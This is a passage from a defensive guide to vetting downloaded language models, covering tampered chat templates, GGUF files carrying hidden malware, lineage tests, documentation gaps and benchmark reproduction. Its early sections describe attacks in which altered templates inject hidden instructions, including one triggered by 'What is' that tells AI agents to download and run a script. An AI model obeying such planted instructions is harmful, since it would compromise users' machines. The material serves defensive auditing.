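Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) separately found in *BadTemplate* that whoever controls the template can add hidden text to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Hugging Face's scans raised no warning when Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to the site.

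### Comparing a template with the original

A template is readable text, so an importer can extract it from a GGUF file and compare it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. A person reading the whole template might miss them, but a comparison program would show them as additions.

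Many differences from the developer's chat template have legitimate causes. OpenAI corrected the gpt-oss-20b template after release, so a conversion made before the correction will differ from OpenAI's current version. Organisations also add their own instructions or safety rules. Fogel and colleagues consider strict comparison impractical for a whole hub because it would flag all these changes. But an importer taking in a few models can look up each difference and also compare the template with the developer's earlier versions.

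If no original is available, the importer can search the template for a condition that checks the user's words and then adds text to the model's instructions. Pillar offers a free scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in templates. An attacker can disguise the trigger or spread the condition over several parts of the template, so any part the importer can't understand is a reason to use another template.

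### Splunk's survey of GGUF templates

The data company Splunk searched January 2026 data from Hugging Face for malicious chat templates. Hodgkinson reports in *Trust at Inference Time* that the hub then listed 156,838 GGUF models with about 219,000 files. Removing duplicates left about 50 templates worth inspecting, and none was malicious. They differed mostly in style or in compatibility with particular programs.

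Splunk's survey probably left out many files. In April, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repos, with 3,130 distinct templates. They found about ten files per repo, compared with 1.4 in Splunk's data. Unless the number of files grew eightfold in three months, Splunk missed most of them, and it could have missed an altered template if the attacker left the first file in the repo clean. The survey also read only about the first 20 MB of each file, which contains the template but not the end of the file.

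### The Malspark scan of November 2026

By November, someone was using both the chat template and the end of the file in malicious models. On 26 November, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repos on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

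According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account Mir2k created 14 repos on 22 November. Twelve were empty and had the names of models that people expected soon. The other two offered "uncensored" models, whose makers have removed the usual refusals. Both worked as language models and had clean chat templates.

Each file also had a Windows program after its last tensor (one of the arrays that hold the weights). A GGUF file's header gives the position of every tensor, and programs that run the model ignore whatever follows the last one, so the added program didn't affect the model's answers. The safetensors loader would reject a file with extra data after the last tensor.

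On 26 November, four days after creating the repos, the account changed both templates. The new ones instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. If a user copied the line into PowerShell, it extracted and started the program hidden in the model file. The program, called ollie, gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

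An importer who inspected the template before the 26th would have found nothing wrong. Pinning that version would have kept out the later template, but the hidden program would still have been in the file. Digests and a signature would have matched, since Mir2k itself had published the files. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. If a user's message contained "What is", their chat template added a false instruction for AI agents to download and run a script. The instruction could work only if the agent had permission to use PowerShell. Malspark couldn't recover everything the script would have installed, so its full purpose is unknown.

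Düzgün's article has "2400+ Victims" in its title but notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Loading a Mir2k model did no harm unless the user ran the printed command, and copies downloaded before the templates changed didn't print it. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far below 2,428.

Five models among 3.27 million repos is a tiny share, and it is a minimum because the scan covered only public repos on one hub on one day. The scan didn't cover Ollama, another service for sharing models, where Timdedid had also put a copy. Hugging Face had already disabled the repos in the JFrog case. A template that was clean on the 26th could have changed the next day, as Mir2k's had changed since the 22nd.

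The scan analysed 572,184 templates without running them, so it may have missed a well-disguised trigger. It also didn't test the weights for backdoors.

### Finding bytes after the last tensor

The importer can detect a program like ollie by comparing the file's actual size with the size its header implies:

expected size = start of the weights + end of the last tensor, measured from that start

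If the weights start 8 MB into the file and the last tensor ends 5,200 MB after that, the file should be 5,208 MB. If it is 5,219.5 MB, it contains 11.5 MB that the model doesn't use. A few bytes of padding are normal, but several megabytes need an explanation. The calculation works even if the extra data is a program that an attacker has compressed so that antivirus software doesn't recognise it.

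Malspark's free tool gguf-radar checks for extra bytes and suspicious templates without running the model. It can also build a clean file with the same weights. The clean file's digest will differ from the publisher's, so the importer should record both digests.

### Checklist before the first run

1. Update Transformers to at least 5.3.0 and Diffusers to at least 0.38.0.
2. List all the Python files in the repo, and search the configuration for `auto_map`, custom pipelines and the names of other repos. Ask the publisher about any that the documentation doesn't explain.
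3. Read any code the model needs before turning on trust_remote_code, and pin both the code and the model. If nobody can review the code, choose another model.
4. Extract the template from the exact GGUF file that will run, and compare it with the original developer's. For a safetensors model, check chat_template.jinja and tokenizer_config.json, because either can contain the template.
5. Supply a reviewed copy of the template when starting the model, so that the program doesn't use the one in the file. In llama.cpp, a common engine for GGUF models, the option is `--chat-template-file`. Then test a conversation of several turns and a tool call, since an unsuitable template can break either.
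6. Check every GGUF file for bytes after the last tensor.
7. Load the model first on an isolated machine. Don't run commands it prints without understanding them, and don't give an agent access to a command line on a machine that holds real credentials.
8. Repeat these checks for every new version, even if the publisher says that only the template has changed.

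## Testing whether a model descends from the one it claims

Many publishers start from an existing model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), quantise it, add an adapter or merge it with another model. The chain of earlier models is the new model's lineage. Lineage matters to an importer because an ancestor's licence may still apply, and because accidental or planted faults in the ancestor's weights may have carried over to the new model. Publishers don't always disclose the parent, as with Cursor's Composer 2, and they can name the wrong one.

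### What publishers declare

On Hugging Face, a publisher can name a model's parent in a tag. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. The tree for one of IBM's Granite models contained 147 models over five generations, and a few lines of descent elsewhere in the data were nearly 40 generations long.

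Among 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, 14.98 percent (about 48,000) had different licences, mostly with looser terms for the child. For example, Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. Some models with non-commercial licences had children under MIT, which allows people to sell copies.

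Some of these changes may be legitimate, since a parent's owner can agree to new terms. But someone who fine-tunes a model can't normally waive another company's conditions. An importer should read the licence of every known ancestor and assume the strictest terms apply until the publisher explains the difference.

The parents' model cards are worth reading too, because a warning on a parent's card may not appear on the child's. On average, a child's card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derived models had cards whose wording suggests a program wrote them. All these figures cover only declared parents, so they don't measure how many publishers leave the parent out.

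### How flaws reach derived models

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed the same kind of tags from 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. Only 136 of these had declared children. There were 419 children in total, of which 43 were also flagged. One flagged parent, a text classifier called distilbert-student, had about 655,000 downloads and 24 children. Only four of the children had moved to safetensors. Most had never been scanned, so the count of 43 may be too low.

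The figure may also be too high, because so many scanner alarms are false. YOLO11, the flagged model with the most children (100), belongs to a family whose ordinary use of `getattr` often sets off scanners. A warning on both parent and child also doesn't prove that the child inherited anything. Fine-tuning normally writes a new weights file, so code hidden in the parent's pickle file would run on the fine-tuner's machine but not carry over to the child. Two publishers who both save in pickle could get the same warning independently. Faults in the weights themselves pass down more directly, as do chat templates and Python files that the new publisher copies. When somebody reports a flaw in a popular model, an importer that has recorded its models' lineage can at least list which of them to recheck.

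### Comparing the weights

An importer who has the files of both the model and its supposed parent can compare their weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose null hypothesis is that the two models began training from separate sets of random numbers. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A tiny p-value is evidence that the models are related.

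The test uses the order of a model's hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. Their order doesn't affect the output, and chance decides it when training begins. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in their places, whereas two models trained separately have no reason to put similar units in the same positions. The test goes like this:

1. Take the same layer from both models and list the weights that feed each hidden unit.
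2. Measure how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other.
3. Pair off the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Check whether the partners have the same positions in their layers.
5. Convert the result to a p-value, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

Step 4 uses Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units. If a layer had ten units and each was paired with the unit in its own position, every d would be 0 and ρ would be 1. Under the null hypothesis all orders are equally likely, so this would have a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of happening (the number of ways to arrange ten things is 3,628,800). Real layers have thousands of units, so the p-values can be far smaller. The p-values are valid whatever data the models were trained on.

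Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models built like Meta's Llama-7B, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values for Llama 2 and its descendants were too small for the computer to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷), while those for Llama 2 and four unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. The test still linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model made by training it on 750 billion more tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2-70B.

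A dishonest publisher can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model still gives the same answers, but its units no longer line up with the parent's. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second version for layers with two sets of weights that apparently must be shuffled together to keep the model working. It pairs the two models' units once using each set of weights, then checks whether the pairings agree. This version also works on models of different sizes, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers had retrained single layers from scratch. It can also show which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta probably kept when cutting it down to make Llama 3.2-3B.

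The second version has no mathematical guarantee behind its p-values, although they behaved as valid p-values should on 141 unrelated pairs. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts, the pair's p-value at one of four checkpoints was 0.027, which would count as a relationship at the usual threshold of 0.05. An importer can set a much stricter threshold, since GPT-2 and its derivatives scored below 10⁻⁶⁰.

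Neither version can distinguish a parent from a sibling. Suppose a publisher claims to have fine-tuned Llama 2 directly but actually started from a stranger's altered copy. The model would still pass as a relative of Llama 2, and the importer would learn nothing about the stranger.

### Comparing the answers

If a model is available only through an online service, the importer has to work from its answers. Simply measuring how similar two models' outputs are isn't reliable. Zhu and colleagues found that those of CodeLlama, a programming model derived from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two models trained separately. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, get round this by asking whether the agreement is unusually high compared with unrelated models:

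1. Choose random short prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" is useless, because almost any model will add "be".
2. Ask the suspect model and its supposed parent for the next token, and count how often they agree.
3. Count how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which should resemble the parent in purpose but not be ancestors of the suspect.
4. Test whether the agreement with the parent is higher than with every control by more than chance would explain.

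For each control, step 4 uses a z-test, which divides the difference in agreement by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = (a − b) / √(2m(1 − m) / T)

Here a is the agreement with the parent, b the agreement with the control, m the average of the two and T the number of prompts. More controls mean more chances of a fluke, so the researchers use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sets stricter thresholds for the smaller p-values and keeps the overall risk at 5 percent. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with its supposed parent 460 times, and that there are three controls (all the agreement rates are invented):

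| Control | Agreements out of 1,000 | z | p-value | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 310 | 6.89 | Below 0.000001 | 0.017 |
| B | 340 | 5.48 | Below 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| A | 380 | 3.62 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

All three p-values are below their thresholds, so the test supports the claim of descent. If control A had agreed 440 times instead, z would be 0.90 and the p-value 0.18, and the test would not support the claim. With the same percentages on 10,000 prompts, however, z would be 2.84 and the p-value 0.002, which passes. The larger sample shows that the 2-point gap is real, but the gap could come from similar training data rather than descent.

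Nikolić and colleagues found the same effect when they tested the method on two collections with more than 600 models in total. With up to 1,000 prompts, about 95 percent of the relationships the method reported were real (its precision). With more prompts, precision fell slightly, while recall, the share of real relationships it found, rose. At 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90 to 95 percent and recall was 80 to 90 percent. They got similar accuracy with only 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the parents and controls tended to disagree.

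The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 percent in a collection of general-purpose models and below 10 percent in a more varied collection. A medical model needs other medical models as controls, or ordinary medical vocabulary will look like evidence of shared descent.

Those figures are for finding an unknown parent among many candidates. Checking a declared parent is easier, and precision for that task was close to 100 percent, with about the same recall. A positive result is therefore good support for the publisher's claim, but a negative one is only a reason to ask questions, since the test misses 10 to 20 percent of models that do derive from the declared parent. The models tested had at most 4 billion weights, and the researchers didn't test cases where publishers deliberately altered a model's answers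 to hide its origin.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact statistical tests that work from the suspect model's text, but they take a lot of resources to run and need the parent model's training data, which most developers don't release. *Stemma* (2026) needs only ordinary text from the suspect, along with the parent's scores for each possible next token, which anyone can get if the parent's weights are downloadable. It too assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to evade the test.

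### The Solar Open dispute

A South Korean dispute in January 2026 centred on a comparison without a proper baseline. The government had chosen Solar Open 100B, made by the company Upstage, for a project to build independent Korean models. On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged on GitHub that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His main evidence was that the two models' LayerNorm weights, which keep the values passing through a model in a steady range, had a cosine similarity of 0.99 out of a possible 1.

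Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, replied the next day before about 70 people from industry and government, Digital Today reported. He presented training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as evidence that Upstage had trained Solar from scratch. He said that Solar shared only about 80,000 of its 196,000 vocabulary entries (41 percent) with the other model, while tokenizers of the same family share more than 70 percent. He also argued that high LayerNorm similarity is normal between unrelated models.

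LayerNorm weights start at 1 and usually stay positive, so their cosine similarity mostly reflects what all models have in common. For example, the weights (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) and (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they differ from 1 in opposite directions. Subtracting each set's average before computing cosine similarity gives the Pearson correlation, which is −1 here.

In Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the company made this correction to its own analysis and added the comparisons it had lacked. These are its figures for the layer with the highest cosine similarity in each pair:

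| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3, a model fine-tuned from it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, Solar was about as close to Phi as to GLM. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights alone can't establish whether one model descends from another, and recommended methods that compare more of the model. Ko apologised, and the dispute ended after three days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

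Some of Upstage's arguments were weaker. Kim said that the disputed weights made up 0.0004 percent of the model and that the other 99.9996 percent was completely different. Ko had compared only that small share, so its size isn't evidence that the rest differs. A different vocabulary doesn't rule out copying either, since a developer can replace the tokenizer and keep most of the weights. The logs and checkpoints are better evidence, provided that outsiders can confirm that the training they record produced the released model.

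*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) alleges that Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, derives from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, because the weights in corresponding parts of the two models have very similar distributions despite different designs and tokenizers. For one group of weights, the paper compares this similarity with only one other pair, two Qwen models that differ much more from each other. After the Solar dispute, one pair seems too few to justify calling a coincidence extremely unlikely. Matching the two models' hidden units one to one, or comparing many unrelated models, would be more convincing.

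The Korean project also shows that parts of a model can have different lineages. On 15 January the government dropped another contestant, Naver Cloud, over the weights of an encoder, a component that turns input into a form the rest of the model can use. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that Naver Cloud had failed the project's "sovereignty" requirement. An importer with a similar rule needs to ask about the lineage of each component.

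### Descent through training data

Developers can also train a model on another model's answers without copying any of its weights, a process called distillation. In September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot AI of doing this on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Two months earlier, researchers had said similar American claims about Kimi K3 lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The weight test can't settle such disputes, because a distilled model trained from its own random starting weights is classed as independent.

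Distillation can pass on traits that nobody would notice in the training data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the teacher's output, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes took on the obsession and answered questions with phrases like "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

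The trait reportedly passes from teacher to student only if they share a base model. If so, a developer who knows both models' lineage can avoid the problem by generating the data with a model unrelated to the student. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that uses a small adapter, so other training methods may not produce it. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the paper couldn't examine this for the GPT models.

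A love of cats is harmless, but an importer reading those number sequences would have found no sign of it. This is a reason to ask a publisher which model generated any synthetic training data, as well as which model supplied the starting weights.

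## Checking the documented properties

A model with a known publisher, safe files and a confirmed parent may still perform worse than its publisher promised. Most of those promises are in the model card. Some suppliers also provide a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's parts and their origins.

### What the documents should contain

A model card conventionally describes the model's training, evaluation, intended uses, limitations and environmental impact, and explains how to cite it and start using it. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, took these headings from earlier research and Hugging Face's own guidance. A bill of materials should identify the model's exact version, supplier, licence, parent model, training datasets and required software, preferably with a digest for each file. CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0, two standard formats for such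 lists, have fields for AI models.

An importer can test some of these entries but not others:

| Entry | What the importer can do |
| --- | --- |
| File sizes, digests, number of weights | Test it directly |
| Benchmark scores, languages, maximum input length | Test it by running the model |
| Parent model | Test it in part by comparing weights or answers |
| Evaluation settings, training settings, who ran the safety tests | Ask for records and look for inconsistencies |
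| Complete list of training data, energy use | Mostly take it on trust, because a list doesn't reveal what the publisher left out |

A collaborator can answer questions about the entries in the fourth row, but an anonymous uploader probably won't, in which case the importer has to take them on trust as well.

### How complete the documents are

In October 2022, Liang and colleagues found 74,970 models on Hugging Face, of which 32,111 had a card. About 74 percent of the cards had a section on training, but only 17 percent covered limitations and 15 percent evaluation. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were better, and 47 percent of them had an evaluation section. Across all the cards, only 27 percent of the evaluation sections contained results that the researchers' text analysis could detect. One of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models and needed about 40 minutes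 for each, so writing a card shouldn't be much of a burden for a publisher who already has the information.

Later figures are hard to compare with these. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 percent of 100 Hugging Face cards, but the cards were a small, varied selection, not a survey of the hub. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to generate CycloneDX bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The bills averaged 54 out of 100 on the program's own completeness scale. Every bill had the model's name and version, and 73 percent had a licence, but only 39 percent listed datasets, 17 percent limitations and 10 percent a safety assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

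None of the bills had an entry for intended use or evaluation metrics. Gaps in the cards can't fully explain this, since *Learning From the Best* (2026) found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The program probably missed information that publishers had written as ordinary prose, a weakness that Erfan and colleagues acknowledge. An importer who receives an automatically generated bill should therefore also read the card before concluding that something is missing.

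Technical reports are longer than model cards but also leave gaps. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 reports on models with downloadable weights, using language models to extract the information and a script to check their quotations. Only one report disclosed all three of the training data mixture, the amount of data and the computing power. Only eight compared the new model with rivals rerun under a single set-up. In the others, any lead the new model shows over its rivals may partly reflect differences in how people tested them.

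The settings behind a score are often missing as well. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results. In 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Developers' own results were the worst documented. The collection relies partly on copies of leaderboards, so it may omit settings that a developer published elsewhere. Moonshot AI, for example, publishes the sampling settings for its reference scores, but an importer should expect to have to ask for missing settings.

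### Repeating a claimed result

1. Pin the model and use the same precision as the publisher. Record the inference engine and its version.
2. Get the same version of the benchmark and count the questions. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems.
3. Copy the publisher's prompt exactly, including any system prompt and worked examples.
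4. Apply the model's own chat template, then print one complete input and read it. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) points out that a widely used test program adds wording to its questions that doesn't suit current chat models.
5. Match the temperature (how randomly the model picks each token), the top-p setting (which rules out unlikely tokens), the limit on answer length, the reasoning effort and the number of runs averaged.
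6. Score the answers in the same way. If a second language model does the marking, use the same one.
7. Save the answer to every question, and read a sample of the wrong ones. Some may be correct answers that the scoring program failed to recognise, or answers cut off at the length limit.

If the publisher won't supply the settings, the defaults in the repo's generation_config.json are a reasonable place to start. It is better to choose the settings before seeing any results, because an importer who tries a dozen combinations and keeps the best score will overestimate the model's performance.

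### How far the settings move a score

In an article on why benchmarking is hard, the research group Epoch AI compared four programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The programs used different prompts, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried various prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the score ranged from 74 to 80 percent. The test has only 198 questions, so chance could explain that range. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) likewise found that temperature and top-p changed the scores of four recent commercial models by at most 1.6 points on two benchmarks, and that reasoning effort changed them by at most 4.2 points.

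The effects are much larger for agents. Epoch reports that changing the scaffold (the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions) moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Fine-tuned models can also depend heavily on one form of prompt. In *Augur* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen model got none of 11 business decisions right with a generic prompt and 8 (73 percent) right with the prompt it would receive in use. With the generic prompt, the models tested often gave verdicts that weren't among the five permitted answers, and a zero that results from this is evidence of a formatting problem but little evidence about judgement.

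The inference engine, the program that runs a model, can change the model's results even without deliberate randomness, when the model always picks its most likely token. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three small models in five engines and averaged the differences over 14 measures. Switching from Hugging Face's basic method to Ollama changed Llama-3.2-1B's scores by 5.5 points on average and Gemma 3 1B's by 1 point. Ollama loads a separate GGUF copy of the model, so the conversion may account for some of the difference. All three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

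Precision has a similar effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that between 49 and 100 percent of outputs differed when the same model ran in different number formats, although a differently worded output can still reach the same answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the type and number of graphics processors and how many questions they handled at once. With 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, or fewer than three of the contest's 30 questions. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

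Faulty software can affect scores more than all of this. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer trying to match the official Kimi K2 service, which had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error. On vLLM, a common inference engine, the same model at first did so badly that the developer called the result "broken". An importer who gets a very low score should suspect the set-up before the publisher. When Epoch AI compared leading models' published GPQA scores with its own results, it found no significant differences, although a test that short would reveal only large exaggerations.

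### When the scores disagree

Suppose a publisher reports 85 percent on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and the importer measures 82 percent. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a score. For a proportion p measured on n questions, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.85 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.13 percentage points. If the importer takes the claimed 85 percent as exact, the 3-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than 1 percent of the time.

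But the publisher's score contains chance variation too. If both scores come from independent samples, the importer has to combine their errors:

SE = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000) = 1.66 percentage points

The gap is now only 1.8 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap this large about 7 percent of the time. The two scores therefore look like strong or weak evidence against the publisher depending on which assumption is used.

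Neither assumption is right here, because both parties used the same 1,000 questions. A question that is hard in one run is probably hard in the other. McNemar's test allows for this by ignoring the questions on which the runs agree:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of questions that only the publisher's run got right, and c the number that only the importer's run got right. These are two invented ways in which the runs could have scored 85 and 82 percent:

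| | Both right | Only publisher's run right | Only importer's run right | Both wrong | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The runs mostly agree | 800 | 50 | 20 | 130 | 3.6 |
| The runs agree no more than unrelated answers would | 697 | 153 | 123 | 27 | 1.8 |

In the first row, chance would produce a split this lopsided only about 3 times in 10,000. In the second row, the evidence is no stronger than it was for independent samples. Two runs of the same model should look much more like the first row, so comparing them question by question usually gives a clearer answer.

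*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of comparison for language models generally. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question test, where a model that gets half the questions right has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparing results question by question and averaging several answers to each can reduce the error in a comparison to 1 or 2 points. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free program that does the calculations from a table of each question's results.

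Real errors may be larger than these formulas suggest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If that applied to the example, the gap would shrink from 2.7 standard errors to between 1.1 and 1.6. Even a gap that is clearly not due to chance shows only that something differed between the runs. The cause could be a setting, a software fault, different weights or an inflated claim.

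To compare the runs properly, the importer should ask the publisher for:

- the model's full answer to each question, and whether the publisher marked it right or wrong;
- one complete input exactly as the model received it, after the chat template;
- the sampling settings, precision, engine version and hardware;
- the benchmark version, the scoring code and a list of any questions left out.

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for such records. A publisher who ran the test recently should still have most of them. A publisher who has lost them may still be honest, but the importer can then only compare totals, which is a weaker check.

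### What a successful repeat leaves open

A model may have seen the benchmark's questions, and even the answers, during training. Repeating the test doesn't expose this, since the model can reproduce the memorised answers each time. One check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model gets 85 percent on the published questions and 65 percent on the new ones, memorisation is a likely explanation, provided that an older model, trained before the benchmark came out, scores equally well on both sets. Agents with web access can also cheat during the test. Epoch AI warns that they sometimes find the original dataset, or a site that has copied parts of it.

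The benchmark may also have little to do with the importer's work. A high score on multiple-choice science questions is poor evidence that a model can summarise insurance claims in Portuguese. *EvalCards* (2025) similarly argues that publishers should list the languages a model was tested in, because calling it multilingual doesn't establish which ones those were.

Safety claims are harder to confirm than claims about ability. An importer might repeat a publisher's test and confirm that the model refuses 98 percent of a fixed list of harmful requests, but attackers can try requests that aren't on the list. GLM-5.2, for example, resisted public hijacking attacks better than the ones CAISI designed for it. A model can also get a high refusal rate by refusing too much, so the importer should also test harmless requests on similar subjects. Neither test is likely to reveal behaviour that someone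 has hidden behind a trigger.

### Building a private test set

A test drawn from the importer's own work deals with the first two problems. It resembles the real task, and the model is unlikely to have seen it. A hospital choosing a model to sort patients' messages, for example, could proceed like this:

1. Take a random sample of past messages and remove personal details. A sample of memorable cases would be harder than ordinary work.
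2. Add rare but important cases, such as a heart attack described in vague terms, and report their results separately.
3. Have two people who know the work write the correct answer for each case independently, and settle their disagreements. If the experts often disagree, no model can score 100 percent.
4. Decide the pass mark before running any model.
5. Run the test with the prompt, template, engine and precision that the hospital will actually use.
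6. Keep some cases unused for checking later versions.

Whoever tests the model should keep the test set off public websites and not share it with the model's supplier. They can tell a collaborator what kinds of cases it covers without showing the cases themselves. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, every test reveals some of the questions to the supplier, which is another reason to hold some back.

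How many cases the importer needs depends on the decision. To estimate an accuracy of p to within m either way, with 95 percent confidence, the number is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

If a model is right about 90 percent of the time, measuring its accuracy with 95 percent confidence takes about 140 test cases for a margin of 5 points, 385 for 3 points and 3,460 for 1 point. Most organisations will find a few hundred cases manageable and a few thousand expensive, especially if experts have to mark the answers.

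Comparing two models requires a separate sample-size calculation. Suppose that exactly one of the two models is right on 10 percent of cases. The importer then needs about 310 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and about 860 cases to detect a difference of 3 points. Ten rewordings of one message don't count as ten cases, because a model that misunderstands one will probably misunderstand the others.

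Detecting rare failures takes a large sample. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). A clean result on 300 cases is therefore compatible with one dangerous mistake in every 100. That would be far too many for the hospital, so it would need either thousands of cases of that kind or a person checking the model's decisions.

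### When the supplier offers only an endpoint

Some suppliers provide only an online endpoint, which receives the importer's text and returns the model's answer. Without the files, the importer can't compute digests or compare weights, and the operator could be running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest operator could also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Unless the operator can prove from inside an enclave which model is running, the importer can check only the answers.

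If the advertised model's weights are public, the importer can run them and compare the two sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this purpose:

1. Choose about 25 prompts that resemble the intended use.
2. Collect about ten answers to each from the published weights, and ten from the endpoint, with the same temperature and length limit.
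3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which they have the same character.
4. Calculate the distance between the two collections:

D = (average match within the first) + (average match within the second) − 2 × (average match between them)

5. Mix all the answers together, deal them into two random groups many times, and see how often D comes out as large as it did for the real groups.

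Suppose pairs of answers match at 12 positions on average when both come from the published weights, 14 when both come from the endpoint, and 9 when one comes from each (these numbers are invented). D is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sources were running the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected quantisation and watermarking (hidden patterns added to the text) a median of 77.4 percent of the time. It always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but caught swaps between close relatives in the Llama family only about 75 percent of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all of those from Azure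 and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI. Each test cost less than a dollar.

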